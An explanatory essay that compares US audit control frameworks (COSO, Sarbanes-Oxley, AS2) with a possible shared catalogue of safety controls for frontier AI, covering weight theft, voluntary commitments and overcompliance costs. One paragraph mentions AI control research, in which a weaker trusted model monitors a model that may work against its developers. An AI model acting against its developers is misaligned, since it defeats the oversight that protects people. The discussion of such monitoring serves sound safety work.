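# How a shared catalogue of safety controls for frontier AI might emerge and harden

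## What a control is, and what a shared catalogue would add

In auditing, a control is a procedure or technical measure that prevents or detects a specified failure. A lock on the stockroom is a control against theft. A monthly comparison of a company's cash records with its bank statements is a control against misdirected payments. Companies on the US stock market have run formal systems of controls for decades, and outside auditors test those of the larger companies against a published standard. The companies that build the most capable AI models also have controls, against much worse dangers than inaccurate accounts, but they share no standard list of them, and outsiders have no settled way to check that the controls work.

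These *frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Many of their developers publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. These frameworks often set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. It found that the frameworks mostly cover the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own.

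### From a risk to a finding

Auditors work from the risk down to the individual control. A *risk* is the possibility that an event will hinder an organisation from achieving its goals. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) takes this definition from COSO, the committee behind the accountants' control framework.

The managers of a hypothetical furniture wholesaler have promised investors a certain revenue for the quarter. Two weeks before the quarter ends, they are short of that figure, and someone records a sale of 400 desks to a customer who never ordered any. The risk is that false sales like this one reach the published accounts.

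The *control objective* is what a control must achieve, stated without saying how. *AS 2201* is the current standard for auditing internal controls from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors. It defines a control objective as a specific target against which to judge whether controls work. For the wholesaler, the target is that every sale in the books took place. Auditors call this "existence or occurrence", one of five kinds of claim that a company makes in its accounts.

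As a preventive control, the wholesaler's software blocks a sale from being posted until a warehouse clerk has matched the invoice to a customer's order and a signed delivery receipt. The clerk earns no commission and does not report to the sales manager. As a detective control, someone in finance compares recorded sales each month with the money customers paid. The wholesaler splits the work between sales and the warehouse because, as the Center for Audit Quality explains, two people are less likely to collude than one is to cheat, and less likely to make the same mistake.

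An auditor then tests two things. *Design effectiveness* is whether the control would work if people followed it. To test this, the auditor can follow one order for desks from the customer's first email to the ledger, using the same screens and papers as the staff. If the sales manager could print delivery receipts, the design would fail, however carefully the clerk matched them. *Operating effectiveness* is whether people did follow the control and whether it worked. The PCAOB ranks the methods for testing this by the strength of the evidence they usually give, from weakest to strongest: asking the staff, watching them, inspecting the documents, and performing the control again. Asking the staff is never enough by itself.

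The auditor samples 40 sales and redoes the match for each. In 37, the papers agree. In the other three, all from the last week of the quarter, the clerk approved the sale with no delivery receipt on file, so the control failed in operation even though its design was sound.

A few lapses do not necessarily make a control ineffective, since the goal is reasonable assurance, not certainty. But the North Carolina State Treasurer lists a rate of lapses above what the auditor expected as an example of a control deficiency. The most serious grade is a *material weakness*, a fault or combination of faults that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts going uncaught. The auditor can reach that verdict without finding any false sales. One material weakness is enough for the auditor to report that the company's controls over its accounts, taken as a whole, are not effective.

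An investor who has never been inside a furniture warehouse can use that result, because the same two words are subject to the same definition and rules of evidence in the report of an airline or a software firm.

### The same steps for a stolen model

A model's *weights* are the file of learned numbers that makes the model work. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals. Few people in the field dispute the risk. Bengio and colleagues list protection of the weights among the common elements of company frameworks. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not law, lists unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, first among its "critical safety incidents".

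Weights are also one of the easier things to protect, because they are a file and a company can know where it is. The know-how behind a model, by contrast, is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak in one short conversation, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research institute RAND. If companies cannot compare their controls over weights, they will struggle to compare most of their other controls.

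Two hypothetical laboratories, Alder and Birch, both promise in their frameworks to protect their weights from theft, and both keep the promise in good faith.

| Step | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Someone steals the weights | Someone steals the weights |
| Control objective | No employee can take a copy out alone | No outside intruder can extract a copy |
| Control | Weights stay on data-centre servers, and two people approve each export | Researchers may keep encrypted copies on laptops, and software blocks large transfers out of the network |
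| Test | A reviewer inspects 50 export approvals | A hired team of hackers spends two weeks trying to break in |
| Finding | Two approvals lack the second signature | The hackers fail to get the weights |

A minister or an insurer reading both findings could not tell which laboratory is safer, because the findings do not share a common scale. The reviewer at Alder checked whether people followed a procedure. Alder has two lapses on record, but nobody has tried to break into its servers. Birch has the cleaner result, but its team only checked whether a barrier held against one kind of attack. The hackers never posed as employees, and a test of the network would miss a laptop carried out in a rucksack. Such a laptop could plausibly hold weights. *Security*, a talk on guarding data centres and weights, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, though the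 speaker expects them to retreat to the data centre.

Part of the trouble is that "theft" doesn't specify who is stealing. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND defined five security levels, with a benchmark for each. As the speaker in *Security* summarises them, level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 against a nation state that has made the company its priority target. If Alder and Birch had each named a level, a reader would at least know which attackers they were trying to stop. These benchmarks are probably the nearest thing to a standard list of controls for this one risk. But in extending the scheme to know-how, RAND describes its framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A company can look up what a given level of protection would take, but it decides for itself whether it ought to reach that level.

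The analogy with accounting is imperfect because nobody can recall a copied file. If the wholesaler's finance team notices the 400 desks in January, it can correct the books before the annual accounts come out. With a detective control, Alder may only learn what it has lost, unless it catches the copying midway. Alder can therefore tolerate fewer lapses than the wholesaler. Two missing signatures in 50 might be forgivable for desks, but either one could have been the theft if the control protects weights.

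### What a list would change

A *control catalogue* is a published list of standard controls, matched to risks, that many organisations use and outsiders can test against. Computer security has had one for years. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts its controls into 20 families, such as access control and personnel security, and gives each control an explanation and a list of related ones. NIST compares the catalogue to a toolbox from which an organisation picks the controls that suit its risks, and says one benefit is a common vocabulary. With a similar list, Alder and Birch could each mark the controls they use, and the paperwork would show the gap in Birch's defence against its own staff.

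A catalogue need not make everyone use the same controls. The PCAOB accepts that a small company with too few staff to separate duties may meet the same objective with other controls, and tells the auditor to judge whether those controls work. Controls can differ quite a lot and still be compared, provided they share an objective and the tests, and the grades for what the tester finds, are comparable.

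Some entries in an AI catalogue would come from *AI control*, the study of how to stop a model from doing serious harm even if the model is working against its developers. For example, a weaker but more trusted model might check its actions. The name is confusing because auditors use "control" in an older and wider sense, which covers a locked door or a second signature as well as a software monitor. A catalogue could list a monitor from AI control research alongside the rule about laptops.

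Formal controls can also lead to *overcompliance*, which is work beyond what the rule requires or the risk justifies, done to be safe from auditors, inspectors or courts. One yardstick comes from the PCAOB, which doesn't use the term but says that an auditor need not test a control whose failure could not plausibly let a material error through, and usually need not test one that merely duplicates another. It would be overcompliance, for example, if the wholesaler hired somebody to file signed receipts for two-dollar fabric samples because its auditor insisted on them.

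*Box-ticking* is producing evidence that a control exists without asking whether it reduces the risk. If Alder's second approver signs every export request within five seconds of its arrival, a reviewer who only inspects the forms will still find every signature in place. On paper, NIST guards against this by counting a control as effective only if it also produces the desired outcome. AI developers seldom seem to go that far. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management. It found that few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. The controls may still reduce risk, but most of these organisations would not know if they failed to.

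### How a practice hardens

Controls of this kind often start as a good idea that a few companies adopt voluntarily. Then customers, investors or rivals come to expect the practice, and a company without it has to explain why. Later a law or regulator may require it, and finally outsiders test whether companies actually do it. This progression from voluntary to expected, to required, to tested is *hardening*. A practice can stall at any stage, and it can be at different stages for different organisations. For example, NIST's catalogue is mandatory for US federal information systems but only encouraged for private firms.

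Accounting shows that controls can be required for a long time without having to be tested. US law has required public companies to keep internal accounting controls since 1977. Since a 2002 act, management at most of these companies has also had to assess the controls every year, but Congress exempted smaller companies from an outside audit of them because of its cost. According to the Center for Audit Quality, a 2009 study by the data firm Audit Analytics found that, among companies that declared their controls effective, the rate of restated accounts was 46 percent higher for those without an outside audit of the controls. The center has ties to the accounting profession, which sells these audits. Companies that skip them also tend to be small and may have weaker controls anyway, so the audits probably explain only part of the difference.

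Frontier AI is near the start of this process. The companies that made the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Bengio and colleagues report a study that found companies had kept such promises unevenly and had done worst on the security of model weights, the risk on which Alder and Birch agree. In September 2026 six companies signed a successor, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, whose aims include "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It is also voluntary. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027.

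The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. Because the standards are internal, six companies could meet the later deadline with six different lists.

Whether those lists ever become one depends on who writes the shared list, how detailed it is, who tests companies against it, and how it changes. The laboratories know their own defences best, but they also have the most to gain from a list of things they already do. The level of detail matters because "keep insiders from copying the weights" and "two people approve every export" could both be entries, and an auditor would test them very differently. Whoever does the testing needs enough access to check more than the paperwork. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, includes deep access and safeguards for the auditor's independence among its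 eight principles. The list also has to change as models and attackers do. NIST puts proposed changes to its catalogue through public review, which keeps the catalogue stable but takes time that AI developers may not have.

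## How accountants agreed on the risks, and who wrote the control framework

US accountants agreed on what can be wrong in accounts about a decade before they agreed on what a good system of controls looks like. They have never agreed on a single public list of controls. Congress made controls compulsory in stages between 1977 and 2002, mostly after scandals. At almost every stage, lawmakers or regulators relied on a text that accountants had already written.

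### Five ways for a figure to be wrong

A company that publishes accounts makes several claims about each figure in them, which auditors call *assertions*. If the furniture wholesaler reports $2 million of desks in stock, it is claiming that the desks exist (existence or occurrence), that the figure covers every desk in stock (completeness), and that it owns them and isn't storing them for somebody else (rights and obligations). It is also claiming that they are worth $2 million (valuation or allocation) and that the accounts describe them properly, for instance by mentioning a bank's right to seize them if a loan goes unpaid (presentation and disclosure). The profession's Auditing Standards Board wrote these five assertions into its standards in 1980, and auditors still use them.

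Each of the five assertions can be false, so they also serve as a list of risks, and each calls for different evidence. To test existence, an auditor picks a desk recorded in the ledger and looks for it in the warehouse. To test completeness, the auditor picks a desk in the warehouse and looks for it in the ledger, because checking recorded desks won't reveal an unrecorded one.

Accountants agreed on assertions fairly easily. Every company keeps its books by the same basic rules, so a figure in a bank's accounts can be wrong in the same few ways as one in a mining company's. But the controls that would catch the error may be very different at the two companies.

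Auditors also had less need to agree on controls, because they used them mainly to save work. According to a rule written by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, auditors began to pay more attention to controls as they moved from checking transactions in detail to checking samples (*Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, 2003). If a control looked sound, the auditor could test fewer transactions. A weak control meant more testing, but it did not by itself earn the company a bad report, so nobody had to settle which controls every company ought to have.

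Frontier AI developers also share a list of dangers, but a looser one. Bookkeeping has fixed rules, so the ways to break them are limited. Nobody has shown that weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own cover everything that could go badly wrong with a frontier model.

### A law in the auditors' own words

In 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor came across companies that had made illegal political contributions. The SEC investigated and found widespread hidden payments of doubtful legality, at home and abroad. Bribery was also an accounting problem, because companies had falsified their records to conceal it. The SEC reported to the Senate in May 1976 and asked for legislation, and Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in December 1977.

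Under the act's internal-control clause, a public company must keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things:

- Staff carry out transactions only as management has authorised.
- They record transactions well enough to prepare proper accounts and keep track of assets.
- Nobody gets access to assets without authorisation.
- Someone compares the records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals and deals with any differences.

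Congress took these provisions from Statement on Auditing Standards No. 1, which auditors had written to guide their own work. All four are control objectives, so a company could meet the third with either a padlock or a password. The act did not require anyone outside the company to check that it had done so.

The SEC proposed in 1979, and again in 1988, that managers should report publicly on whether their controls worked, but it never issued a final rule. Richard Steinberg, who later led the drafting of the COSO framework, recalled why in the SEC Historical Society's *COSO at 30 Years* (2015), a panel discussion that COSO helped to fund. He said companies had complained about the cost and pointed out that there was no clear definition of "effective" control. *CPA Audit Quality*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), recommended that the SEC adopt its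 proposal and also require auditors to review what managers reported.

### Who wrote the framework

In 1985, amid concern about a rise in fraudulent accounts, five private bodies sponsored a commission to study the causes. People called it the Treadway Commission after its chairman, James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner. The sponsors were the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the American Accounting Association, the Financial Executives Institute, the Institute of Internal Auditors and the National Association of Accountants. They represented, respectively, auditors in public practice, academics, finance chiefs, internal auditors and management accountants.

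The commission reported in 1987, with recommendations for companies, auditors, regulators and teachers. One was for the sponsors to merge their various definitions of internal control into a common reference point. The sponsors took on the job as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, or COSO. David Landsittel, who sat on the project's advisory council, recalled that the Auditing Standards Board, the internal auditors and the financial executives each had their own pronouncements on internal control, and that there was no single benchmark.

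They invited bids and chose Coopers & Lybrand, one of the largest US audit firms. The work began in August 1989 and should have taken about a year, but lasted until September 1992. More than a thousand people contributed through interviews, questionnaires, workshops and field tests, among them chief executives, legislators and regulators. An advisory council included executives from IBM, AT&T and Shell Oil. According to Steinberg, his team at Coopers made the final decisions on the wording, and COSO's board could accept or reject the result.

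The framework defined internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance about three kinds of objective: effective operations, reliable financial reporting and compliance with the law. It divided that process into five components:

- The *control environment* is the integrity and competence of the people in charge and the tone they set.
- *Risk assessment* is the work of finding out what could stop the organisation from reaching its objectives.
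- *Control activities* are the approvals, comparisons and locks that most people would think of as controls.
- *Information and communication* is getting the right facts to the people who need them.
- *Monitoring* is checking that the rest of the system still works.

So only one of the five components consists of controls in the everyday sense. Several critics had noticed how little of the draft, which had nine components, dealt with such controls. In a letter to COSO (1991), Robert Rito, head of internal audit at the retailer Kmart, objected to the weight that the draft placed on ethics and management philosophy. He wrote that most auditors had no training in judging such things, and that the emphasis implied a company with excellent ethics could be forgiven for letting one person do two incompatible jobs. Donald Perry, an accountant in California, said he had looked through 163 pages and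 the appendices for guidance that a company could use to assess its controls, and found none.

Georgia Power, an electricity company, said the draft was too long and a full yearly evaluation would be prohibitively expensive. It also warned that a public report might lead readers to expect every major control to be working, which it thought impossible. Harris Technology Group argued in a letter that "reasonable assurance" might be enough for financial data, but that the public would want more from the controls on screening blood for HIV or on a space shuttle's life support. The same doubt about "reasonable assurance" applies to the controls over model weights.

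Other correspondents liked the draft. Armco Steel and the manufacturer Harsco expected it to help them assess their own controls, and an internal auditor at Varian, an electronics company, thought a common standard would make different companies' reports easier to compare. These early letters came from a handful of people who cared enough to write, so they are better evidence of what the objections were than of how many companies shared them.

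### The lists that COSO left out

COSO told companies what a good system would achieve and left them to choose the controls. It explained in a later edition of the framework that two organisations with identical objectives and structures could have different control activities, because different people run them and use their own judgement. The nearest thing to a list in the 1991 draft was a set of evaluation tools in an appendix, including a reference manual and a checklist. Rito called the checklist verbose but thought his staff at Kmart would find it useful. The auditor from Varian could not work out what the letters "O, F, C" in one column stood for. They were presumably the three kinds of objective: operations, financial reporting and compliance.

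Companies and their audit firms therefore built the working lists themselves. The usual form is a *risk-and-control matrix*, a table that links each important figure in the accounts to the ways it could be wrong and to the controls that should prevent or catch the error. A row from the furniture wholesaler's matrix might look like this:

| Figure and assertion | Risk | Control | Who and when | Auditor's test |
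|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage costs: completeness | Hauliers deliver desks in the last week of the quarter, but nobody records their bills until the next one, so costs look too low | Compare the dispatch log with the recorded bills, and enter an estimate for any that are missing | Accounts supervisor, at the end of each quarter | Start from the dispatch log and redo the comparison for two quarters |

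The first two columns of such a row would look much the same at any company that pays hauliers, but the next two depend on the company. A firm with better software might match deliveries to bills automatically every night, while at a very small one the owner might do it. *PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 2*, a guide for finance managers by Ramos and West (2004), covers the same steps in order, from identifying significant accounts and relevant assertions to documenting controls and testing their design and operation.

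The matrices probably came to resemble one another anyway, because the same few audit firms saw so many of them. In 1996, GAO's *The Accounting Profession* found that six firms audited more than 78 percent of the roughly 16,000 publicly owned companies. A partner who had seen a control work at one client could suggest it to the next. But each company's matrix was private, so investors could not look up which controls were normal. The six companies that signed the accord are due to begin in a similar way.

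### From advice to law

The framework first gained legal weight in banking. After the savings and loan crisis, in which hundreds of US lenders failed, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act in December 1991. The act required managers of larger banks to report on their financial controls each year and outside accountants to examine their reports. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation cited the COSO report in its proposed rules as an example of an acceptable standard.

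This upset the GAO. Donald Chapin, a senior official there, wrote that the final report fell short of what the Treadway Commission had wanted from managers' reports, and that it might even encourage managers to pay less attention to controls. COSO's chairman, Robert May, replied that the report did exactly what the commission had asked for, and that the GAO was faulting it for not reflecting the agency's own priorities. *The name of the GAO's game is more legislation*, an article by the Financial Executives Institute, records the exchange. The institute was one of COSO's sponsors and, as the article's title suggests, was hardly neutral. The article quotes the chairman of the advisory council, who said the GAO really wanted outside auditors to examine companies' controls.

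COSO did give way on one point, after the GAO and others complained that managers' reports under the framework would not properly cover the protection of assets from theft or misuse, which the 1977 act required. In 1994 COSO published an addendum defining controls for that purpose.

Outside banking, companies could still ignore the framework. Larry Rittenberg, who later chaired COSO, admitted that it had less effect in the 1990s than its backers had hoped. He said auditors were used to debits, credits and clear structure, and found it rather loose. It spread through the major auditing textbooks and the students who read them. The Auditing Standards Board proposed writing COSO's definition of internal control into the auditing standards, and the AICPA made the change in 1995. This changed the words auditors used but did not require companies to publish anything about their controls. In 1996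 the GAO reviewed two decades of studies and hundreds of recommendations on auditing and financial reporting, and concluded that reforms to internal control had been limited.

Two of the largest accounting frauds in US history then came to light. The energy trader Enron collapsed in late 2001. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as assets, which greatly inflated its reported profits. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and originally required every such company's auditor to give an opinion on that assessment.

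The act does not specify what managers should measure their controls against, so the SEC had to decide. It first proposed to borrow a definition from the auditing standards. Several commenters objected that this text explained how auditors should plan their work, but not what managers should count as effective control. A committee of the American Bar Association doubted that the rules could work without such criteria. In its final rule of June 2003, the SEC required managers to use a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that had followed due process, including public comment. The framework had to be unbiased, complete and relevant, and had to allow reasonably consistent measurements.

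The SEC said that COSO's framework qualified but declined to make it compulsory, and it named Canadian and British frameworks that also qualified. Landsittel estimated that about 99 percent of companies used COSO's anyway.

However, the SEC adopted only part of the framework. Its rule covers controls over financial reporting, including the protection of assets, but leaves out most of what COSO said about efficient operations and obeying the law, partly because outside accountants had not traditionally tested controls beyond financial reporting. The SEC also did not supply the missing list of controls. It expected evaluation methods to differ between companies, and mainly required managers to test both the design and operation of their controls, keep evidence, and never call the controls effective if they had found a material weakness.

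Sarbanes-Oxley also ended the profession's control over the standards for auditing public companies. The SEC had long had the legal power to set these standards but had accepted those of the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board. Congress gave the job to a new body, the PCAOB, under the SEC's supervision. Exactly two of its five members must be or have been certified public accountants. Writing a full set of standards would take time, so in April 2003 the board temporarily adopted the profession's existing ones. The SEC approved the board's first standard on auditing controls, AS2, in June 2004.

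### Whose yardstick it was

Steinberg suggested that Congress might never have included section 404 if the framework had not already existed. He led the drafting, so he has a stake in that view, but the failed proposals of 1979 and 1988 and the bar association's letter lend it some support. The timing does too, since COSO had taken three years to write its framework and the SEC had less than one between the act and its final rule. A regulator starting from nothing would probably have produced a worse framework or taken much longer.

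The bank law counts against Steinberg's claim about Congress. Legislators passed it nine months before COSO published the framework, so they were willing to require reports on controls before a finished standard existed. The framework seems more likely to have made such laws easier to carry out than to have made them possible.

A good deal of evidence also supports a less flattering reading, that the profession wrote the standards for judging its own work until it lost that privilege through scandal. Auditors wrote the words that Congress used in 1977 and the standards that the SEC accepted until 2003. All five of COSO's sponsors came from accounting and finance, and Rittenberg himself later suggested adding a body for company directors. Steinberg said that Coopers had put a lot of money into the project partly because the result "might become a standard on the subject", and that his team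 had kept in mind that the SEC or Congress might one day require reports on controls.

The audit firms may have wanted new work, but they were slow to take it. The GAO found that in the 1990s they were reluctant to give assurances about controls because they feared lawsuits. The framework also drew complaints from the GAO, which wanted more from managers, and from some companies, which wanted to do less.

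The profession also lost less in the scandals than this reading implies. It lost its power over the audit standards, which govern how an outsider tests a company's controls, but it kept the framework, which describes what good control is. The SEC's approval made the framework more influential than it had ever been. COSO revised it in 2013, again with the help of an audit firm, this time PwC, the successor to Coopers & Lybrand. The story of a lost privilege fits the audit standards much better than it fits the framework, for which "ready expertise" seems a fair description.

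The framework had been in print for nine years when Enron collapsed, but that had not been enough to get it used, and most companies had been free to ignore it. Rittenberg recalled that when the new audits began, in 2004 and 2005, many companies that had thought their controls were good found that they were not. Some of those faults were surely serious, though others may have come to light only because the first audits were so exacting.

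## How far overcompliance went under the first audit standard

The first audits under section 404 were demanding partly because AS2 required so much, and partly because auditors and companies did more than it required. In one survey of large companies, the first year cost an average of $4.36 million per company. Perhaps a third of that went to setup and overdue repairs, and perhaps a quarter to overcompliance, but both shares are informed guesses because the surveys are rough.

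### What AS2 required

When the PCAOB (2004) announced that the SEC had approved Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS2), PCAOB chairman William McDonough said that auditors had "merely considered" controls in the past and would now have to test them in detail. AS2 required the firm that audited a company's accounts to also audit the controls behind them. Several requirements in the standard, which is reproduced in full in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), made this second audit a large one.

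The standard set a low threshold for a serious fault, or *material weakness*, which was any fault that left "more than a remote likelihood" of a material error going uncaught. A fault was a *significant deficiency*, the lesser grade, if the possible error was only "more than inconsequential". The word "remote" came from an accounting rule on possible losses, which classes future events as probable, reasonably possible or remote, where remote means that the chance is slight. "More than remote" therefore meant "at least reasonably possible", but an auditor who missed the note explaining this could easily take the phrase to cover almost any fault that might matter. Small faults could also add up to a serious one, so auditors had to judge them together as well as individually, which required a list of them.

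Auditors also had to cover nearly every large figure in the accounts. Each year they needed evidence about the controls for every relevant assertion in every significant account, so they could not test the routine controls in rotation, a third at a time. An account could be significant because of its size alone. AS2 gives the example of fixed assets, such as buildings and vehicles. An auditor checking only the accounts might skip the controls over them, because the company rarely buys or sells any and the risk is low. In an audit of controls, the account was significant if its balance was material.

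At companies with many sites, the auditor had to test controls at every site that was financially important by itself. Even if head office had good controls, the auditor also had to run tests covering "a large portion" of the company's operations, which AS2 did not define with a number. At a chain of 150 similar shops, none of them important alone, an auditor might have had to visit dozens.

Auditors had to do much of this work themselves. For each major class of transactions, such as online sales, they had to perform at least one *walkthrough*, in which they followed one transaction, such as an order for desks, to the ledger and questioned the staff at each important step. For routine controls, they could use tests done by the company's internal auditors, but their own work had to supply the "principal evidence" for their opinion.

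Finally, the auditor had to give two opinions, one on whether the controls were effective and one on whether management had assessed them fairly. If managers admitted that their controls were ineffective, the auditor could approve the assessment and find the controls ineffective in the same report. To give an opinion on the assessment, the auditor had to examine how managers had reached it. Managers could not count the auditor's tests as evidence for their own conclusion, so the company and its auditor often tested the same control separately.

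Companies objected to this duplication before AS2 took effect. The PCAOB's *Background and Basis for Conclusions* describes 189 letters about the draft. Some companies wanted auditors to check only how managers had done their assessment, and others wanted them to pick a few controls to test according to risk. The board refused because it thought a review of managers' work would give too little assurance, and that readers would assume the auditor had tested the controls directly. Investors supported the board and called the expected cost reasonable, before anyone had been billed for an audit under the standard.

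AS2 did leave auditors some room for judgement. They could skip duplicate controls, as they can today, and did not have to search for faults less serious than a material weakness.

### One monthly calculation

Suppose the furniture wholesaler owns $3 million of racking, forklifts and lorries. It spreads their cost over ten years, which accountants call *depreciation*, and software calculates the monthly charge of $25,000. As a control, an accounts assistant recalculates the charge each month and initials the sheet.

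This control carries little risk. The wholesaler buys only a few lorries a year, the depreciation charge barely changes from month to month, and an error would be small and easy to spot. But $3 million is material for a company of this size, so under AS2 fixed assets are a significant account and depreciation is a major class of transactions.

The company has to write the control down, because missing documentation is itself a deficiency. It also has to test the control, preferably using someone other than the assistant who performs it, because the auditor should not rely on the assistant's own test. The auditor then follows one lorry from the purchase invoice to the accounts and checks some of the company's testing.

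In March the assistant was on holiday and nobody initialled the sheet. The auditor can treat the gap as harmless only after gathering more evidence than originally planned, so somebody has to redo the March calculation and write up the result.

The table gives invented hours for two versions of this work. In the lean version, the company and the auditor do roughly what the text requires, and the auditor relies heavily on the company's tests, as AS2 allows for depreciation. In the cautious version, the company draws a flowchart, has a second accountant recalculate all twelve months, and holds a meeting about March. The auditor repeats much of the company's testing.

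| Step | Who | Lean hours | Cautious hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write up the control | Company | 4 | 10 |
| Test it | Company | 4 | 12 |
| Explain the missing initials | Company | 2 | 8 |
| Follow one lorry through the books | Auditor | 3 | 3 |
| Check the company's tests | Auditor | 1 | 5 |
| Review the explanation | Auditor | 1 | 2 |

If an hour costs $50 for the company's staff and $200 for the auditor, the lean version costs $1,500 and the cautious one $3,500. The $2,000 difference is trivial for one control. But if the wholesaler has 400 controls and 300 are as routine as this one, treating those 300 cautiously adds $600,000 a year.

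Even the lean version includes work that the risk hardly justifies. An auditor who only had to check the accounts could have recalculated the year's depreciation and ignored the assistant's initials. AS2 itself therefore required some of the excess, and a company that followed it exactly would still have spent too much on its most routine controls.

### Why people did more than the text required

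Managers had no rulebook of their own. Ramos and West point out that detailed guidance arrived only with AS2, which the PCAOB wrote for auditors. Their guide for finance managers explains, in a section headed "Not Just for Auditors", that auditors had to judge the quality of the company's assessment and documents. If managers had too little evidence, the auditor had to decline to give an opinion. A finance manager therefore had good reason to copy the auditor's methods, even where a lighter check would have been enough.

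The companies that signed the accord could end up in a similar position. If their internal standards are vague, the auditors' checklists may become the standard in practice.

Auditors had reasons to be careful too. Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron, had collapsed after the scandal. By the end of 2005 the PCAOB had more than 400 employees and had carried out several hundred inspections of audit firms. An inspector could criticise an auditor for testing too little, while the client paid for any unnecessary tests. *The Auditor's Guide to Understanding PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 2* (Ramos and West, 2004) told auditors to be ready to justify any departure from answers that the regulators' staff had published, even though those answers were not official rules.

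Audit firms also feared lawsuits. That fear had made them reluctant to give assurances about controls in the 1990s, and AS2 now required them to do so publicly. Still, the argument that fear caused overcompliance rests mostly on these incentives. The number of inspections shows how closely the PCAOB was watching, but not how much extra testing auditors did in response.

Auditors also had a financial reason to be cautious, because audit firms generally set their fees by the hours they expect to work. The fees far exceeded the forecasts. In January 2004, Financial Executives International (FEI), which had helped to sponsor COSO under its earlier name, the Financial Executives Institute, surveyed 321 companies. They expected to pay their auditors an average of $590,000 for the new work and to spend 12,000 hours of staff time, PR News reported. When FEI surveyed 217 companies in March 2005, the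 average fee was $1.3 million, according to Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*. Staff time was more than 26,000 hours, according to *Section 404 implementation*, an article that draws on the same survey.

Both figures were a little over twice the forecast. The audit firms' interest in higher fees can't easily explain the whole overrun, since the companies gained nothing from their own staff's extra hours. Staff presumably spent some of those hours meeting auditors' demands, but they probably spent others on work that managers thought was needed anyway.

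Inexperience made all of this worse. Ramos and West warned auditors that AS2 was long and complex and that many of its procedures would be new to them. Companies' first assessments were generally due by 16 March 2005, only nine months after the SEC approved AS2. A team that has never assessed its controls does not know which ones matter, and under a tight deadline it may be easier to document everything than to argue about what to leave out.

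### What the first years cost

The SEC estimated in its 2003 rule that managers' assessments would cost an average of $91,000 per company each year, not counting the auditor's fee. The 217 companies in FEI's March 2005 survey had average revenue of $5 billion. On average, they spent $1.34 million on staff time and $1.72 million on consultants, software and other outside help, which together is more than 30 times the SEC's estimate. The auditor's fee averaged another $1.3 million.

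The comparison is rather unfair to the SEC, whose average included thousands of much smaller companies. But large companies also underestimated the cost. In January 2004, FEI's respondents predicted a total of $1.94 million, less than half of what the 2005 respondents reported.

The four largest audit firms paid for a study of their own. Charles River Associates' *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Costs and Remediation of Deficiencies* (2005) covered a random sample of 90 of the firms' clients among the 1,000 largest US companies. The average cost was $7.8 million, about a quarter of which was the auditor's fee. The clients' auditors supplied the figures and had to estimate the companies' internal spending, which makes the total less reliable. The companies were also larger than those in FEI's sample, with average revenue of $8.1 billion. In both samples the cost was roughly 0.1% of revenue, which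 suggests that the two studies' findings are closer than their headline figures imply.

Both studies also support the PCAOB's prediction that most of the cost would come from companies' own work, although that work largely followed the auditor's rulebook.

FEI repeated its survey in later years. The results for companies above the $75 million size limit appear in PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006), Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* and InvestmentNews' *Corporations spend less on Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008).

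| Financial year | Companies | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 217 | $4.36 million |
| 2005 | 238 | $3.8 million |
| 2006 | 172 | $2.9 million |
| 2007 | 168 | $1.7 million |

Different companies answered each time, and FEI's president warned against comparing the last two surveys directly. The downward trend is still hard to doubt.

Estimates of how much costs fell in the second year differ. The audit firms had expected a drop of 46 percent. *Audit Law's Costs Decline, Survey Shows* (2006) reported that a later survey for the same firms found a 44 percent fall in the average large company's cost, from $8.51 million to $4.77 million. FEI found a fall of only 16 percent. Writing for FEI's research arm, Sinnett complained in *Ask FERF Sarbanes-Oxley Compliance* that costs had fallen less than even the big audit firms had predicted.

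The audit firms wanted to show that the first bill was a one-off, while FEI's members wanted lighter rules. FEI's figures probably deserve more weight on companies' internal spending, because the companies reported it themselves.

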